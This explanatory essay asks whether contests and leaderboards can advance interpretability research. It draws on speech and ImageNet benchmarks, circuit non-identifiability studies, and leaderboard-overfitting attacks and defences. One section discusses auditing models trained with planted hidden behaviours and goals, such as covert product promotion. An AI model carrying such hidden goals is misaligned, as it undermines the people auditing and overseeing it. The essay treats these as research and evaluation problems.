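# Can competitions and leaderboards drive interpretability research without being gamed?

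## How shared tasks worked in speech and vision, and what interpretability would need

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of artificial intelligence research that explains a neural network's behaviour by the computation its internal parts carry out. Developers write the procedure that trains a network, but the network learns its abilities from data, so a company can sell a system whose workings nobody there understands. Interpretability researchers try to explain how the trained network works. They have many methods but no settled way to tell which is best.

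Researchers in speech recognition and computer vision once had a similar problem and dealt with it through shared tasks. A shared task is a public research problem with common data, one agreed score and a test that the organisers score themselves. The results often go on a leaderboard, a public ranking of methods by score. Interpretability researchers now run contests and leaderboards of their own. The worry is gaming, which means raising a score without improving what it was meant to measure, whether or not anyone breaks a rule. The history of speech recognition and computer vision is a good guide to what shared tasks need in order to work at all.

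### Speech recognition and word error rate

The shared task came out of a funding shortage. In 1964 the US National Academy of Sciences set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), chaired by John Pierce, a research executive at Bell Laboratories, to judge research on machine translation. ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) reported that nobody had yet translated general scientific text by machine and that nobody was likely to soon. When Nelson (1967) covered the report for *Science*, only a few US institutions still had machine translation projects, including Georgetown University and the CIA.

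Pierce turned to speech recognition in 1969, in a letter to the *Journal of the Acoustical Society of America*. *Fred Jelinek* (Liberman, 2010), an obituary of the IBM speech researcher, quotes it at length. Pierce wrote that the typical researcher built an elaborate system that did very little or failed in some obscure way, and that nobody learned anything the next person could use: "The work has been an experience, not an experiment." Pierce also thought that a machine able to take general dictation would need a native speaker's knowledge of the language, which implied that engineers should stop and wait for the science. Liberman, a linguist, judges that the letter did even more damage than the ALPAC report. Most American companies and academics left the field or retreated to small problems, such as recognising isolated words from a short list. From about 1975 to 1986, US agencies funded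 almost no research on speech recognition or machine translation.

Jelinek's group at IBM kept going and answered Pierce's complaint by comparing algorithms on fixed training and test recordings, with a score that a computer calculated. In 1986 Charles Wayne, who was starting a new speech programme at DARPA, the US military's research agency, extended the method to compare rival research groups. Every group in the programme got the same data and took the same test. From 1987 a neutral body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), prepared and scored the tests.

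The score was word error rate. NIST starts from a reference transcript, an accurate written record of what the speaker said, and counts how many words the system got wrong:

WER = (S + D + I) / N

S is the number of words the system substituted, D the number it deleted, I the number it inserted, and N the number of words in the reference. If a speaker says "the bill passed the senate on Tuesday" and the system writes "the bill has passed a senate Tuesday", it has inserted "has", substituted "a" for "the" and deleted "on". That makes three errors in seven spoken words, or 43%. ISIP's *Scoring*, a teaching page on speech recognition, explains that the scoring program has to align the two texts before it can count errors. The count then requires no human judgement.

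The early tests used people reading newspaper text aloud. As systems improved, programme managers moved to harder material, and by 1995 the test was radio news, which included music, background noise and unscripted talk. *Measurements in Support of Research Accomplishments*, an account of the NIST tests, reports that the lowest error rate in that year's pilot was 27%. *1998 Broadcast News Benchmark Test Results* (Pallett, Fiscus and colleagues, 1998) reports that the best system's error rate on broadcast news was 16.2% in 1997 and 13.5% in 1998. The lowest error rate had halved since 1995, but the comparison is rough because the recordings changed from year to year. NIST also ran significance tests on the results. In 1998 IBM had the lowest error rate, but its lead over a French national laboratory and over Cambridge University was not statistically significant.

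Researchers disliked this at first, and many complained that the constant testing made them feel they were back in kindergarten. Liberman gives several reasons why it won them over. Newcomers could start with a well-defined problem and the data needed to work on it. Groups that had worked separately came to share goals and assumptions. Perhaps most important, the test results gave DARPA proof of gradual progress, which helped it defend stable funding over several decades, even while the technology still lacked an application that everyone wanted. Over that time, a great many small improvements made speech recognition good enough for many uses, without any major breakthrough. Liberman is an admirer looking back, and there is no speech programme without shared tests to compare with this one. Still, the contrast with the period before 1986 is hard to dismiss, since Pierce had complained that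 results did not accumulate.

### ImageNet

The best-known shared task in computer vision was the ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge, which ran every year from 2010 to 2017. Entrants trained their programs on about 1.2 million photographs, each labelled as one of 1,000 kinds of object. They then received test photographs without labels, sent in their programs' guesses, and learned the results when the competition closed. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes how the organisers built the challenge and what happened in its first five years.

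The main score was top-5 error. A program could name five objects for each photograph, and the organisers marked it right if any of the five matched the label. They allowed five guesses because labelling everything in more than a million pictures would have cost too much. Each picture had only one label, and a photograph labelled "strawberry" might also contain an apple, so a program that answered "apple" first would have lost a point for being right. For N test images, with C_i the label of image i and c_i1 to c_i5 the five guesses,

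error = (1/N) Σ_i min_j d(c_ij, C_i)

where d is 0 when a guess matches the label and 1 when it does not. The minimum picks out the best of the five guesses, and the average over all images is the share that the program missed completely. The organisers also tried counting only the first guess, and a version that penalised confusing two dog breeds less than confusing a dog with a ship. All three measures put the entrants in the same order, so from 2012 they kept the simplest.

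The winners' error rates below come from Russakovsky and colleagues for the years up to 2014. The later rates and the numbers of entries come from the organisers' closing presentation, *Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge (ILSVRC) 2017*, by Park, Liu and colleagues (2017).

| Year | Winning top-5 error | Entries |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 28.2% | 35 |
| 2011 | 25.8% | 15 |
| 2012 | 16.4% | 29 |
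| 2013 | 11.7% | 81 |
| 2014 | 6.7% | 123 |
| 2015 | 3.6% | 157 |
| 2016 | 3.0% | 172 |
| 2017 | 2.3% | 115 |

The first two winners described each picture with hand-designed features and fed those to a standard classifier. In 2012 a team from the University of Toronto entered a deep neural network with 60 million parameters, later known as AlexNet, which learned directly from the pixels. Its error rate was 16.4%, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up, which used the older approach. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* estimates that the jump equaled three to six years of progress at the earlier rate, depending on whether progress is measured by the error rate or a transformation of it, but that earlier rate is based on only two contests. In 2013 the vast majority of entries used the same type of network, and in 2014 almost all did.

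Shared tasks worked both when progress was gradual, as in speech recognition, and when it was sudden, as in vision. In 2012 the vision contest also showed that a large gain was real sooner than a series of separate papers would have, because everyone had worked on the same pictures and nobody could attribute the ten-point gap to an easier test. The contest was not solely responsible for the gain, since the Toronto team also needed fast graphics processors and a very large set of labelled photographs, although the photographs were part of the contest.

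A fixed test also lets people find out why scores went up. In ImageNet's object detection task, programs had to draw a box around every object of certain kinds. The winning score rose from 22.6 out of 100 in 2013 to 43.9 in 2014, but the organisers had added training pictures between the two contests, so the gain might have come from the data. Russakovsky and colleagues trained the 2013 winner's method on the larger set, and it scored 26.3. The same team's 2014 method, trained on the same set, scored 32.0. The extra data therefore accounted for about four points of the team's improvement, and the better method for nearly six.

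### What the arrangement relied on

In both speech and vision, the training data was public, anyone could enter, and a referee scored each system's test output against answers the entrants had not seen. This setup works only under certain conditions.

Competitors have to agree on what counts as doing the task. This is easy with a transcript, since few people dispute which words a newsreader spoke. It took more work for ImageNet's organisers, who picked their 1,000 categories so that none contained another. When the task included locating objects as well as naming them, they dropped categories such as "New Zealand beach" that have no clear edges.

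Scoring has to be automatic and quick. Speech researchers who had objected to a test twice a year ended up scoring their own systems every hour, a pace that a panel of experts could not match. Frequent scoring lets many small improvements accumulate, because researchers can change one thing, check the score, and keep or discard the change.

The organisers have to know the right answers, called the ground truth, independently of the methods they are testing. In both fields ordinary people could supply these answers, because people understand speech and recognise strawberries without any theory of how they do it. Labelling the photographs was also easier than competing. The organisers searched the web for pictures of a given category and had crowd workers remove the wrong ones, whereas an entrant's program had to choose among all 1,000 categories. This helps explain why the labels stayed useful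 after the programs overtook people at the full task. According to figures collected by AI Impacts, the better of the human annotators who tried that task had an error rate of 5.1%, and the winning program beat that in 2015.

Shared tasks also use a held-out test, a set of cases that the organisers keep from participants while they develop their methods. It guards against overfitting, which happens when a method captures accidental features of the examples its makers tuned it on and so does worse on new examples of the same kind. ImageNet's organisers published the 2010 test labels after the contest but kept every later set secret. Participants can still overfit to a secret test by submitting repeatedly.

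Finally, the score should rise only when a method serves the real aim. According to Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, a measure that tracks something well tends to stop tracking it once people aim at the measure. This problem differs from overfitting, in which a method does well on old examples but fails on new ones. Under Goodhart's law, a method can score well on new examples too and still not deliver what the score stood for, so keeping the test cases secret doesn't help.

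Word error rate was fairly hard to game, since the obvious way to make few errors on unfamiliar broadcasts is to transcribe them well. But it did not account for processing time, and the best system of 1998 took about 2,000 times as long to process a recording as the recording lasted. NIST therefore added a second contest for systems that ran in under ten times the length of the recording, where the best error rate was 16.1%. *Measurements in Support of Research Accomplishments* also reports how well the transcripts worked for finding news stories. On a scale where 1 is perfect, one university's search engine scored 0.567 with flawless transcripts and 0.508 with a machine's. Search quality fell only slowly as word errors increased, and errors in the names of people and places predicted it better than errors overall. Word error rate was thus an imperfect measure of how useful a transcript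 was for search, but the two were related closely enough for the score to be a useful guide.

### What interpretability researchers look for

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers. Each layer receives a list of numbers, combines them using weights that were fixed during training, and passes a new list on. The numbers computed inside the network for a particular input are called its activations. Researchers can read all the weights and activations, so the difficulty is working out what they mean.

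*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a review by researchers from companies and universities, explains that single neurons, the units in a network's layers, respond to several unrelated things, so researchers can't assign one meaning to each neuron. The leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction in the space of activations, a pattern spread across many neurons. This works as long as few concepts are active at once. Researchers call such a concept, or its direction, a feature, though the word has no agreed formal definition.

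A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a tool for finding features. It is a small second network that rewrites each list of activations as a few active entries from a very large dictionary and then tries to rebuild the original list from those entries. In a common version, training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ_i |f_i|

where x is the original activations, x̂ the rebuilt version, and f_i the strength of dictionary entry i. The first term penalises bad copies. The second penalises using many entries at once, and the researcher sets the balance with λ. The researcher then reads through the texts that switch an entry on and guesses what it stands for. The copies are still rough. Sharkey and colleagues cite an experiment that put an SAE with 16 million entries inside GPT-4, a large language model from OpenAI, and left it predicting text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

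To build a probe, a researcher starts with a concept, such as whether a sentence is in the past tense, and trains a simple classifier to predict it from the network's activations. If the classifier succeeds, this shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the network uses it, because a probe detects only correlation.

To learn what the network uses, researchers interfere with it. In an ablation, they disable a component, or replace its activation with a neutral value such as its average, and see how the output changes. Patching is more precise. Suppose a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" with "Paris" and the same sentence about the Colosseum with "Rome". The researcher records one component's activation during the first sentence and inserts it while the model processes the second. If the answer shifts from "Rome" towards "Paris", that component carries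 information the answer depends on. After enough of these experiments, a researcher can propose a circuit, a subset of the network's components and connections said to carry out a given task.

### Where the fit is doubtful

Organizers of shared tasks in speech and vision scored systems on their answers, regardless of how the systems reached them. They got past Pierce's objection by rewarding whatever worked and leaving the science for later. Interpretability researchers cannot leave it for later, because the explanation is what they are trying to produce.

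Some of the conditions look easy to meet. A program can ablate everything outside a proposed circuit and measure how closely the rest reproduces the full network's behaviour, which is called faithfulness. This takes fairly little compute. Fresh inputs for a held-out test are not hard to find either, since anyone can write more sentences.

It is much less clear that the field has an agreed task. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network's decisions as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or achieve some other practical goal. A group that wants to predict failures and a group that wants to edit a model's behaviour could both accept this definition and still want different contests. They might not even divide the network into the same parts, because the dictionary entries an SAE finds depend on its training data.

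It is also not obvious that a better score means a better explanation. A circuit that includes the whole network is perfectly faithful but explains nothing. Similarly, an SAE with a large enough dictionary can hold one entry for every example and reconstruct each example exactly using a single entry. The formula above would then give it little penalty, even though the dictionary would just be a list of the data. Sharkey and colleagues think that sparsity stops being a good proxy for interpretability well before this extreme, once it is optimised strongly enough, and that perhaps no proxy will work.

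Interpretability differs most from speech and vision in its ground truth. A crowd worker can confirm that a photograph shows a strawberry but not that a network computes something in a certain way, and experts may not know either. For example, researchers trained a small network on modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, where 9 plus 5 makes 2. The network learned a method based on Fourier transforms, which treat numbers as combinations of waves, rather than adding and carrying as a person would have expected. Researchers understood this only in retrospect. For most behaviours of a large language model, no one has an explanation of that kind, so organisers would have no correct answer to score entries against.

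## Which interpretability claims can be checked against a known answer

Contests are still possible despite the shortage of known answers, because some kinds of interpretability claims are much easier to check than others.

### What a scorer could compute

The easiest claims to check are about how a model behaves over a stated set of inputs. Suppose an entrant claims that a model answers "yes" to 2% of the questions in some large collection. Organisers can run the model on 10,000 questions drawn at random and count the "yes" answers. If the claim is right, the measured rate will usually be within 0.3 percentage points of 2%, and a larger sample would narrow that margin. The score is the gap between the claimed rate and the measured one. It doesn't show how the entrant got the number, and the entrant could have run the model too. In one recent contest, entrants instead estimate a network's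 average output from its weights.

Organisers can check the predicted effect of an intervention in much the same way. A researcher might claim that a certain group of neurons holds the name of a city, so that patching in their activations from the Eiffel Tower sentence will change the model's answer from "Rome" to "Paris". The scorer makes the swap for many pairs of sentences and reports the fraction that have the predicted effect, called interchange intervention accuracy. This score doesn't cover untested swaps or show whether a different explanation would have predicted the same results.

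Checking a claim about a network's mechanism requires a network whose mechanism is already known. Organisers can build or train a network to compute something in a particular way, then ask entrants which components perform the computation. The scorer counts the correct components they found and the incorrect ones they included. *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) provides a collection of networks trained this way. A method that scores well on them may not work as well on networks trained without a prescribed mechanism.

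Organisers can also plant a behaviour without knowing its mechanism. They might train a model to recommend one company's products whenever a user mentions travel, then ask entrants what is odd about it. AuditBench, a collection of language models with hidden behaviours, works this way. The organisers know the right answer because they wrote the training data, so they can check each entrant's description against that answer, although somebody has to judge whether the two match. They don't score the mechanism, so an entrant could get full marks by questioning the model until its replies revealed the behaviour, without examining its internals.

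Claims about what a feature means are harder to settle. Say an SAE has a dictionary entry that switches on for texts about Paris, and a researcher labels it "Paris". A scorer can show the label to a person or a language model, ask which new texts will switch the entry on, and count the correct predictions. The label "French cities" might score just as well unless the test includes texts about Lyon. Even a label that perfectly predicts when the entry switches on doesn't show what the rest of the network does with it.

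Some of the claims that matter most for safety are claims of absence, such as "this model has no hidden goal". Failed searches can't prove such a claim, however many there are, though one clear example of a hidden goal at work would refute it. Organisers can instead score the method behind the claim. They can train hidden goals into some models but not others, then count how often the method finds a goal and how often it raises a false alarm. A method that finds 19 out of 20 planted goals probably misses few goals planted in the same way. This result is much weaker evidence that the method would find goals a model picks up by accident in ordinary training, because those may look quite different inside the model.

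Claims of completeness, such as "these components are all that matter for this task", are also hard to check. In a network with 20 connections, a computer can test all 1,048,576 subsets of them. GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model that researchers often use for this work, has more than 30,000 connections between its components, which gives too many subsets for any computer to test.

### Two circuits for one behaviour

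When organisers have no known answer for a circuit, they can measure its faithfulness to the full network instead, but more than one circuit can pass this test.

XOR, short for "exclusive or", is the rule that outputs 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network can compute it with four hidden units, each either on (1) or off (0). Unit P switches on if at least one input is 1, Q if both are, R if only the first is, and S if only the second is. The network outputs 1 if P − Q + R + S is at least 1.

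| Inputs | P | Q | R | S | P − Q | R + S | Total | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Disabling R and S by setting them to 0 leaves a total of P − Q, which still gives the right output for every input, so P and Q form a perfect circuit. Disabling P and Q instead leaves R + S, which is also right for every input. The two circuits are the same size and share no units, and they work differently. P and Q together detect "at least one but not both", while R and S detect two separate cases. An organiser whose answer key listed P and Q would give no marks to an entrant who found R and S, even though both circuits are perfectly faithful.

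Removing units one at a time doesn't settle the matter. The network still gets every input right if only P, only R or only S is removed, but without Q it gets the input 1, 1 wrong because nothing cancels P. A researcher might conclude that Q is the one essential unit, yet R and S compute XOR correctly without P and Q.

Even a single circuit can have several interpretations. Suppose a neuron's activation is the sum of the two inputs, so it is 0, 1 or 2. A researcher who counts any activation above 0.5 as "on" will say that the neuron computes whether at least one input is 1, while a researcher who uses a cut-off of 1.5 will say that it computes whether both are. The interpretations of later neurons have to be consistent with the chosen cut-off, which rules out some combinations but can leave many.

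Statisticians call a model identifiable if the data can pin down a single set of values for its parameters. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, borrowed the term and asked whether the usual tests in interpretability can pin down a single explanation. They used trained networks small enough for a computer to try every possibility. One had learned XOR with two hidden layers of three neurons each. The researchers ran every circuit in it and measured

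circuit error = 1 − (1/N) Σ_x 1[S(x) = g(x)]

where N is the number of test inputs, S(x) is the circuit's output on input x, and g(x) is the full network's output. The bracket counts 1 when the two match and 0 when they don't. The error was zero for 85 different circuits. On average, each of these had about 536 consistent readings as a set of logic gates, which makes 45,543 explanations in all.

The team also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and swapping activations to search for groups of neurons that behaved like the algorithms' intermediate steps. Both algorithms fit, and the team found 159 ways to map them onto the network, each with perfect interchange intervention accuracy.

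Larger networks made the problem worse. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and none of the trained networks had exactly one. Preferring the simplest interpretation didn't narrow them down to one either. Training a network to compute several logic gates at once did reduce the number, perhaps because it left fewer unused components, but the effect levelled off after four gates. In a bigger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

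Méloux and colleagues leave open whether this matters. Someone who only wants to predict or control a network can use any explanation that lets them do so. A contest that scores predictions can therefore accept several explanations as equally good. But if a contest checks a list of components against an answer key, its organizers have to be sure that the key is the only right answer.

### Circuits in language models

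Tiny networks trained on logic gates might be a special case. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) looked for the same problem in GPT-2, mainly on a standard task called indirect object identification. The model reads a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" and should prefer "Mary" to "John" as the next word. The researchers found one circuit for the task, then found a second by searching again with a penalty for reusing the first circuit's connections. Each circuit got every test sentence right with all other connections set to zero. The circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections, each under 4% of the model's total, and shared only 96, or 4.1% of the connections that appear in either.

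The researchers then ran the search 20 times. The circuits averaged 99.6% accuracy, but only 11 connections appeared in all of them. When the researchers dropped the penalty and started from 20 random points, the circuits shared 20 connections, so the penalty explains little of the variation between circuits. On eight other sets of language tests, pairs of circuits overlapped by 5% to 11%.

The circuits may still share something essential. Chen and colleagues found that three of the 11 shared connections were enough by themselves to get 86.7% of the sentences right. Removing any one of the three from the full model made almost no difference, but removing any two cut accuracy to about 31%. A search that could not use the three connections found no good circuit for the task as a whole, and succeeded only after the researchers split the sentences by the order of the names. A short route through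 GPT-2 seems to matter a great deal for this task, while the connections around it can apparently vary a lot.

The overlap also depended on what the circuit had to reproduce. With a different search method, circuits that only had to favour the right name overlapped by as little as 6%. When the circuits had to match the full model's probabilities for every possible next word, the lowest overlap was 34%. Organisers could therefore use stricter tests, which seem to rule out more explanations.

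Chen and colleagues point out that benchmarks with a planted circuit and benchmarks that reward the smallest circuit both assume a single right answer. The assumption is safer for a planted circuit because the organisers can take steps to make it true. Gupta and colleagues, for example, trained their networks so that components outside the intended circuit had no effect on the output. In the XOR network above, this would mean training the network so that R and S had no effect.

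Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, examined what it would mean for an audit if a model had several valid circuits. The European Union's AI Act requires companies to document the general logic of high-risk systems, and two competent auditors who study the same system ought to file compatible accounts. Using GPT-2 small and the same task with the names, Mahale listed seven choices an analyst must make, such as how to disable a component and how to score the result, and took every option from a published implementation. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit. A fixed program turned each circuit into a short statement about which layers perform the task and how widely the computation is spread.

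Two randomly picked combinations of the seven choices gave different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement (41% of the total) was that the work happens in the early layers, and the next most common (28%) was that it happens in the late ones. Agreeing on how to score the circuits, the most influential choice, would have reduced the disagreement only to 59.4%.

Much of the disagreement came from circuit size. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size and left size out of the statements, the disagreement rate fell to 27.1%, compared with 38.2% for random circuits. So the circuits carry information, but two auditors would still contradict each other about a quarter of the time.

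The headline figure probably overstates the problem for another reason. A third of the circuits had only ten connections, and the smallest ones got about half the sentences right, which is no better than guessing. Circuits that can't do the task can be expected to disagree about where it happens. Mahale also covered only one model and one task, and excluded 52% of the combinations because no circuit met the required threshold. Some scoring methods lost far more combinations than others.

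### Different circuits, perhaps the same computation

A more reassuring reading is that circuits can look different and still capture the same computation. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) defend this reading in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* with experiments on Pythia, a family of open language models. (Jingcheng Niu also worked on *All Circuits Lead to Rome*.) They gave five models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, a copying task. The model sees a sequence such as A B C D, then filler, then A B C again, and should produce D. The researchers drew the words from four frequency bands and added a fifth set that mixed them. They ran the circuit search three times for each set in each model, producing 75 circuits. On average, circuits from different bands shared between 37% and 76% of their connections, depending on the model.

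If the circuits for rare words contained connections specialized for rare words, those connections should help little with common ones. To test this, the researchers started with the connections that appeared for all five sets of words and added those that appeared for only one set. The added connections improved accuracy on the other sets 81% to 97% as much as on the set they came from. In the four larger models, the connections that appeared for at least three of the five sets alone recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

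A test that finds no difference is informative only if it could have detected one. Makou and colleagues therefore trained small networks to either copy a word from the prompt or look up the answer in a memorised table, depending on a cue at the start of the prompt. They disabled groups of components and confirmed that six of the networks used different parts for the two jobs. The same procedure then found circuits that overlapped by only 21%, and the connections specific to one job did not help with the other.

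These results are partly compatible with those of Chen and colleagues. Chen's team pushed the search away from answers it had already found, so one would expect less overlap in their results than in those of Makou's team, who changed the words but otherwise let the search run as usual.

The conflict with Mahale is more direct. Mahale checked whether pairs of circuits got the same sentences right, as they should if they captured one mechanism. The pairs agreed on 60% of the sentences, about what chance would produce. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.015, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Makou's team reports agreement of 78% to 93% in the larger models, but two circuits that are each right 90% of the time would agree on 82% of cases by chance. The team's transfer experiments are better evidence, but they cover only copying and a smaller replication on matching verbs to their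 subjects, all within one family of models. They don't show that GPT-2's circuits for the name task are interchangeable.

Both readings count against scoring contest entries by how closely a circuit found in an ordinary network resembles a reference circuit. If GPT-2 has several mechanisms for a task, there is no single correct circuit to compare entries with. If it has one mechanism that different searches describe differently, this scoring would penalise entrants for differences that don't matter. Organisers would do better to score what the circuit does on inputs and interventions that entrants haven't seen.

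### Whether known answers can make a scoreboard

Some researchers doubt that interpretability can have a useful scoreboard. In *Zach Furman's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, Furman argues that mainstream machine learning can move fast on weak evidence because public benchmarks soon expose bad ideas. No benchmark measures whether researchers understand a network's internals, so an interpretability researcher who works the same way can stay wrong for a long time. Furman's examples are methods, including SAEs, that drew a lot of excitement and then stalled when follow-up work found that many of the insights were noise or held only in selected cases. Furman concedes that this is a bit harsh and still sees some promise in SAEs. He suggests that researchers ask, before publishing, how they might be fooling themselves and what test would reveal it.

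Furman's main evidence is a study of a computer chip. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied standard methods from brain research to the MOS 6502. Engineers understand this chip completely, and a simulation can track all 3,510 of its transistors. Jonas and Kording treated three video games as the chip's behaviours, disabled each transistor in turn, and checked whether each game still started. Disabling any of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, and another 186 transistors each stopped only one. The transistors do simple jobs, such as helping to add two numbers, and none is specialised for a particular game, so it would be naive to conclude from these results that the chip has "Donkey Kong transistors".

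Watching the transistors was no more reliable than disabling them. The chip's design shows that a few of them have no direct connection with brightness, yet their activity closely tracked the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen. A neuroscientist who saw the same pattern in a brain cell might have named the cell after brightness. Researchers take the same risk when they label an SAE's dictionary entry from the texts that activate it.

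The study used basic methods and simulated only the games starting up, so more careful experiments might have got further. But anyone could tell that the methods had failed only because the chip's design was known. Jonas and Kording therefore recommended testing methods on systems with known workings before trusting them on brains. One of InterpBench's creators made the same point in reply to Furman. If researchers can build realistic enough networks with known answers, they can find out which methods work, and the remaining problem is making the networks realistic.

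Furman agreed that this work was valuable but worried about how the networks would be trained. If researchers train a network normally, they can't be sure it learned the algorithm they expected, but if they force it to learn a particular algorithm, it may no longer resemble networks trained for ordinary use. So Furman would not trust a score on such networks enough to treat a higher score as progress in itself.

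The objection is strongest against planted circuits. It is weaker against scores for predicting behaviour or the effects of interventions, because organisers can get those answers by running an ordinary network. But an entrant may be able to predict behaviour without any explanation, and in the XOR experiments, many incompatible explanations all predicted the effects of interventions perfectly.

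## What a hidden test protects against, and what repeated submissions do to it

Organisers who have a right answer to score against still need to keep it from the entrants. A hidden test does this well the first time someone uses it. If a researcher finishes a method before seeing any results, luck is about as likely to lower the score as to raise it. But contest entrants usually submit, see a score, change something and submit again, and each score gives them a little information about the hidden answers. Over many rounds, this can lead to adaptive overfitting, in which a method fits one particular test because its makers used the scores to choose it.

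### The best of many entries

Scores can mislead even if nobody learns anything from them. Suppose a hidden test has 50 yes-or-no questions, and a method would get 50% of all such questions right. Its score on these 50 will vary by chance, with a standard error of

√(p(1 − p) / n) = √(0.5 × 0.5 / 50) ≈ 0.07

where p is the true accuracy and n the number of questions. So the score will typically be about 7 percentage points off. Now suppose 100 equally good methods take the test and make their mistakes independently. The highest of 100 random draws from a bell curve is on average 2.5 standard errors above the middle, so the leader will score about 68%. That is 18 points too high, and the leader is no better than the entrant in last place. With 1,000 questions the leader would be only about 4 points too high.

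The table gives the same calculation for other cases, still assuming a true accuracy of 50%. The last three columns show how many points too high the top score will be on average.

| Questions | Standard error | Best of 10 entries | Best of 100 | Best of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 7.1 | 10.9 | 17.7 | 22.9 |
| 1,000 | 1.6 | 2.4 | 4.0 | 5.1 |
| 10,000 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.3 | 1.6 |

The size of the test matters much more than the number of entries. The figures are somewhat pessimistic, because real entries often share methods and make the same mistakes, so 100 of them behave like a smaller number of independent entries.

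### An attack by majority vote

An entrant can do much better by using the returned scores to build a new entry than by picking the luckiest one. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack that needs no knowledge of the subject. The attacker submits many lists of random yes-or-no answers, keeps the lists that score at least 50%, and then submits the most common answer to each question among the kept lists.

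This works because each list kept for scoring above 50% matches the hidden answers slightly more often than chance, on about 56% of the questions in a 50-question test. Taking a majority vote across the lists tends to cancel out their random errors, while their small leans towards the right answers add up. After 100 random submissions, the combined list will score nearly 80%, compared with about 68% for the best single list, but it would still score 50% on new questions.

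With k submissions and n questions, the attacker's false gain grows in proportion to √(k/n). The gain from picking the luckiest of k fixed entries grows much more slowly, as √(log k / n). Blum and Hardt tried the attack on a simulated contest with 12,000 answers, of which 4,000 determined the public score. The public score climbed steadily, while accuracy on the other 8,000 stayed near 50%. Kaggle, a website that hosts machine learning competitions, rounded scores to about five decimal places. Such rounding does little to stop the attack, which still works when each returned score is off by as much as 1/√n, or 1.6 percentage points in this example.

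### Leaderboards that give away less

Blum and Hardt's defence, the Ladder, returns a new score only when an entrant has clearly improved. The organisers choose a step size, η, and the Ladder compares each submission's error rate with the entrant's best so far. If the new rate is lower by more than η, the Ladder reports it, rounded to the nearest multiple of η. Otherwise it reports the old best again, and the entrant learns only that the submission did not clearly improve on it.

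Error rates run from 0 to 1, so an entrant can improve by η only about 1/η times, however many submissions they make. This limits how much they can learn about the hidden answers. Blum and Hardt proved that, with high probability, the displayed best score stays within a constant multiple of

(log(kn) / n)^(1/3)

of the true error rate of the entrant's best submission. This holds for any strategy the entrant might use. They also proved that no leaderboard can guarantee an error that shrinks faster than √(log k / n), so there is limited room for a better method.

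The step size η is hard to choose in advance, so they also designed a version that sets its own step by requiring each improvement to exceed its standard error. They ran it on 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle contest on predicting photo quality. The rankings hardly changed, and the differences were not statistically significant. That contest already had little overfitting, so the test shows that the Ladder does little harm to an honest contest. The evidence that it stops cheating comes from the simulated attack, where it kept the bias small.

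The Ladder has two weaknesses that matter for small contests. First, it assumes that each entrant has one account. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the number of test questions needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Second, *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports a flaw in the Ladder that causes severe overfitting when the test is small. Blum and Hardt's guarantee doesn't help with small tests either, because for 50 questions and 100 submissions, even with the best step size, their formula gives 95% confidence only that the displayed score is within about 94 points of the truth.

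Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, dealt with the wider problem of a researcher who wants to check many ideas against the same held-out data. Their algorithm, Thresholdout, works as follows:

1. The researcher proposes something to measure, such as a classifier's accuracy, and the program computes it on both the public training data and the hidden data.
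2. If the two values differ by less than a threshold, such as 0.04, with some random noise added, the program returns the training value. The researcher already had this number, so learns only that the two roughly agree.
3. If they differ by more, the program returns the hidden value with noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget, B.
4. When the budget runs out, the program stops answering.

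The noise comes from differential privacy, a set of methods for publishing statistics about a group without revealing much about any one member. Dwork and colleagues proved that, with probability at least 1 − β, all answers to m questions will be within τ of the truth until the budget runs out, provided that the hidden set has on the order of

√B × ln(m/β) / τ²

examples, leaving out a smaller logarithmic factor. Since m appears only inside a logarithm, a researcher can ask an enormous number of questions as long as few of them reveal overfitting.

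They demonstrated the danger with pure noise. Each of 20,000 examples had 10,000 random attributes and a random label, so no classifier's true accuracy could beat 50%. Half the examples were for training and half were held out. The simulated researcher kept attributes that seemed to correlate with the label in both halves and combined the 500 strongest into a classifier, which appeared to be over 63% accurate on the same held-out half. When the researcher could check the held-out half only through Thresholdout, the reported accuracy stayed close to the truth. When the team made 20 of the attributes weakly informative, the procedure with Thresholdout still found a good classifier.

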